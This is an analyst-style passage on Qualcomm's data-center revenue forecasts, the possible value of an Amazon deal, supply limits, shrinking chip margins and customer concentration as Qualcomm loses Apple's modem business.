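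Data-center sales could in principle be part of IoT, which includes networking gear, but IoT revenue grew only 4% from a year earlier. If $650 million of it had come from data centers, everything else in IoT would have shrunk by almost a third, whereas in July Qualcomm had forecast a roughly flat quarter. Palkhiwala had also said custom-chip revenue would start in the December quarter. Qualcomm had some data-center revenue before then from Alphawave's connectivity products, but it does not report the amount.

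The forecast was better than the $539 million analysts had predicted, according to Prior (2026) in *Qualcomm's (NASDAQ: QCOM) Chip Margins Crater*. Prior also reports that Qualcomm began shipping AI processors for cloud data centers in October and will announce the quarter's results on 2 February 2027.

Qualcomm's forecast growth for the December quarter depends on data centers. The company expects total revenue of $10.4 billion to $11.2 billion, with a midpoint of $10.8 billion, up from $10.44 billion in the September quarter. Without the $650 million from data centers, the midpoint would be $10.15 billion, which is below the September figure.

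Qualcomm expects phone-chip revenue to fall by a mid-single-digit percentage from the September quarter, which would leave it at about $4.9 billion, down from $7.8 billion in the December quarter of 2025. Data-center revenue would replace a little over a fifth of that year-over-year decline.

### From $650 million to $5 billion

If Qualcomm only just meets its December target, it will need another $4.35 billion in the following three quarters. Growth of 46% a quarter would be enough:

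| Quarter ending | Data-center revenue at 46% growth | With a one-quarter stall |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | $650 million | $650 million |
| March 2027 | $950 million | $650 million |
| June 2027 | $1.38 billion | $950 million |
| September 2027 | $2.02 billion | $1.38 billion |
| Fiscal 2027 | $5.0 billion | $3.6 billion |

On this path, 40% of the year's revenue arrives in the last three months, so even a short delay would be costly. The last column shows what happens if sales stay flat in the March quarter and each later step comes three months late. Qualcomm would miss its target by $1.4 billion. Its growth outside handsets would be about $6.5 billion instead of $7.9 billion, too little to replace the roughly $7.5 billion it earned from Apple in fiscal 2026.

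The custom chips are the less risky part of the plan. Qualcomm had started making wafers for them by July and, if Prior is right about October, has begun deliveries on schedule. It has also launched phone chips in larger volumes than these. But a hyperscaler needs boards, memory, cooling and power before it can use a new chip, and a delay in any of those could push orders into fiscal 2028 even if the chips are ready.

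The accelerators are riskier. HUMAIN's purchases should grow in the second half of fiscal 2027, and the first HBC product is not due until mid-2027. When asked about prospects beyond the first two custom-chip customers, Amon said that HBC was going according to plan and that Qualcomm would demonstrate it on working silicon in the coming quarters. A successful demonstration could bring in new customers, but probably too late to add much revenue before fiscal 2027 ends in September.

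If Qualcomm does bring in $2 billion in the September quarter of 2027, its revenue will be running at $8 billion a year. It would then need to nearly double that rate to meet its fiscal 2029 target, which looks much more manageable than tripling its fiscal 2027 total.

### What Amazon could add

Amazon's share of this revenue is unknown. The cases below, which are illustrations and not forecasts, assume that fiscal 2027 is the first year of the deal. They compare Amazon's payments in fiscal 2029 with Qualcomm's total revenue of $43.1 billion in fiscal 2026, its $15 billion data-center target and the $7.5 billion of revenue from Apple.

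| Case | Total paid | Paid in fiscal 2029 | Share of fiscal 2026 revenue | Share of fiscal 2029 data-center target | Share of Apple revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, spread evenly over ten years | $60 billion | $6.0 billion | 14% | 40% | 80% |
| Ceiling, slow start | $60 billion | $3.5 billion | 8% | 23% | 47% |
| Partial, over five years | $15 billion | $3.0 billion | 7% | 20% | 40% |
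| Partial, over ten years | $15 billion | $1.5 billion | 3% | 10% | 20% |

In the slow-start case, Amazon pays $1.5 billion in the first year, and its spending rises by $1 billion a year to $10.5 billion in the tenth. This is more realistic than equal spending every year, which would require Amazon alone to buy more in fiscal 2027 than Qualcomm plans to sell to all its customers.

None of the cases replaces the Apple revenue by fiscal 2029. Qualcomm's yearly handset revenue across all customers had already fallen by about $3.7 billion in fiscal 2026. Only the first case would make up for that drop, though Amazon's purchases would come close with slow growth.

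Sales in the first few years would be a poor guide to the final total. By the end of fiscal 2029, Amazon would have paid $7.5 billion in the slow-start case, where the total eventually reaches $60 billion, and $9 billion in the five-year partial case, where it is about to stop buying. An order for another generation of chips would be a more useful sign than a good year of sales.

Adding these amounts to Qualcomm's targets would also be a mistake. Qualcomm did not raise its $5 billion target after the deal, so it had probably already counted Amazon's orders.

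Amazon would also provide only a modest part of the profit growth Qualcomm is targeting. In June Qualcomm set a target of more than $18 in adjusted earnings per share for fiscal 2029. It earned $10.54 in fiscal 2026. If Amazon paid $6 billion a year and Qualcomm made a 24% pre-tax margin, the rate for its chip business in the September quarter, the deal would add $1.44 billion, or about $1.35 a share, before tax. Qualcomm needs an increase of almost $7.50 a share, so most of it would have to come from other customers, other products and share buybacks.

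### Supply before demand

Amon blames supply for holding back data-center revenue. "We don't have a demand issue; it's a supply issue," he told analysts in November, Wheatley reported. Qualcomm says it has secured the wafers and memory for its fiscal 2027 target, so it may have enough supply for about $5 billion of sales that year but not much more.

Amon said in July that the shortage extended to wafers, assembly and testing, including the machines that test finished chips. Extra wafers therefore help little if a company cannot also get its chips packaged and tested.

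Amon told investors in June that Qualcomm buys more than a million wafers a year made with the most advanced processes (Qualcomm). At a 30% gross margin, about what the company's guidance implies for custom work, chips that sell for $5 billion would cost $3.5 billion to make. If all of that went on wafers at $20,000 each, Qualcomm would need 175,000, about a sixth of what it buys in a year. The actual number would be lower because some of the $3.5 billion would go on packaging, testing and memory.

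The end of the Apple business could free up a similar amount of manufacturing capacity. If Apple's modems earned Qualcomm's usual gross margin, $7.5 billion in modem sales cost about $3.8 billion to make. But a foundry cannot always switch capacity from modems to AI chips, because the two may use different manufacturing processes. Phone chips also use little of the advanced packaging that many data-center chips need, so the smaller phone business should help with wafer supply more than with packaging.

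Amon responds to concerns about supply by saying that Qualcomm's size helps it in a shortage and that it has built up inventory. That is reasonable, but outsiders will find the inventory hard to interpret because a growing stock of chips could be a reserve against shortages or a sign that customers are buying less than planned.

The evidence mostly supports Amon's account of a supply shortage, though a chief executive would rather report one than a lack of demand. Qualcomm is raising prices across its markets, it cited supply when it reduced sales to Apple, and its December target was well above what analysts expected. But firm orders from two customers don't mean there is wider demand for Qualcomm's accelerators.

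### Lower margins on custom work

The chip business's pre-tax margin was falling before Qualcomm shipped these custom chips. It was 27% in the March quarter of 2026, down from 30% a year earlier, according to Qualcomm's *FY2026 2nd Quarter Earnings Release*. It was 26% in the June quarter, down from 30% (Qualcomm), and 24% in the September quarter, down from 29% (Prior).

Higher prices for wafers, packaging and memory contributed to the fall, as did phone makers' choice of cheaper processors and data-center development costs. A year earlier, Qualcomm had named data-center investment as the main reason for a lower chip margin, StatementDog reported. Qualcomm expected adjusted operating expenses of about $2.7 billion in the September quarter of 2026, including the cost of Modular and of data-center products that were not yet earning revenue. Its capital spending more than doubled in fiscal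 2026, to $2.49 billion.

Rasgon, the Bernstein analyst, called the margin outlook "lousy" after the November results. Qualcomm's shares fell more than 6% that evening even though its data-center forecast had beaten expectations. Prior attributes the fall to weak handset sales and lower margins.

Qualcomm's answer is to raise prices by a double-digit percentage. Amon described this as passing on higher costs, but adding only the extra cost to the price would not restore the gross margin. Suppose a chip costs $51 to make and sells for $100, a margin of 49%. If the cost and price both rise by $6, Qualcomm still earns $49 per chip, but its margin falls to 46%. It would have to charge about $112 to return to 49%. A double-digit increase could do that if customers accept it.

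Prior reports that Palkhiwala expects gross margin to return to 48–50% by the March quarter. According to EconoTimes, however, Qualcomm will not get the full benefit of its price increases until the second half of fiscal 2027, which starts just after that quarter. If the range excludes custom chips, as it did in July, they would lower the reported gross margin by 1.5 to 2 points, to between 46% and 48.5%, even after a full recovery.

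The loss of Apple makes the lower margin more serious. At a 49% gross margin, $7.5 billion of sales brings in about $3.7 billion of gross profit. Qualcomm would need to sell more than $12 billion of custom chips at a 30% margin to earn as much. At that margin, Amazon's $6 billion a year would bring in $1.8 billion, about half of the $3.7 billion.

Qualcomm still expects custom chips to raise its operating margin, so comparing gross profit alone would be incomplete. Investors can begin to check this in February, though one quarter of early shipments may not be typical.

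### A few large buyers

Two cloud customers account for most of the $5 billion target, according to Prior. If each planned to spend $2 billion and one spent half that, Qualcomm would lose $1 billion, or 20% of the target. It has few other data-center customers to make up the difference in fiscal 2027.

Qualcomm responds that both relationships are long-term and cover several generations of products. This gives it some protection because changing suppliers in the middle of a design is slow and expensive, but customers can still leave more easily at the end of each generation. Apple bought Qualcomm modems for years before replacing them with its own, and the hyperscalers also have strong chip-design teams. Qualcomm listed customers "vertically integrating", or making for themselves what they used to buy, among the risks to its June targets.

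Even at the $60 billion ceiling, Amazon would provide a smaller share of Qualcomm's chip revenue than Apple has. Apple provided about 20% in fiscal 2026. Qualcomm expects $40 billion of revenue outside handsets in fiscal 2029 and wants that to be about two-thirds of its chip business, which implies total chip revenue of about $60 billion. Amazon would provide 10% of that if it spent $6 billion that year. The data-center division would depend far more on Amazon, which would provide 40% of its target revenue.

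Qualcomm's best protection would be selling standard products to many companies. Amon said in July that Qualcomm was discussing accelerators, connectivity and server processors with nearly every leading data-center company. Until some of those talks lead to orders, the division will depend on a few purchasing decisions.

### If AI spending slows

Wheatley reported in November that investors were increasingly worried that AI spending could not last. Binding purchase orders would protect Qualcomm for a few quarters, but the warrant does not require Amazon to keep buying.

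In a downturn, Amazon might keep buying custom chips if they were cheaper to run than Nvidia's. But it would also want to keep its own Trainium program busy, and it would have less need for an extra supplier once chips were no longer scarce. Qualcomm could therefore lose orders sooner than Amazon's older suppliers. Amon argues that demand exceeds supply, but that applies to the current market and is little reassurance about a downturn.

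A slowdown would help Qualcomm's phone business, however, because weaker demand from data centers should lower memory prices. Palkhiwala estimates that the Android slump costs Qualcomm more than $1.50 a share, which comes to about $1.6 billion. Data-center sales of $5 billion at a 24% pre-tax margin would earn $1.2 billion. In fiscal 2027, a full recovery in Android phones could make up for losing all of that profit, although phone makers would probably take several months to increase their orders.

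The protection would be much weaker by fiscal 2029. At the same margin, $15 billion of data-center sales would earn $3.6 billion before tax, about twice what the Android recovery would bring back. By then Qualcomm would also have spent several more years developing accelerators and server processors, and it could not count on Apple to return.
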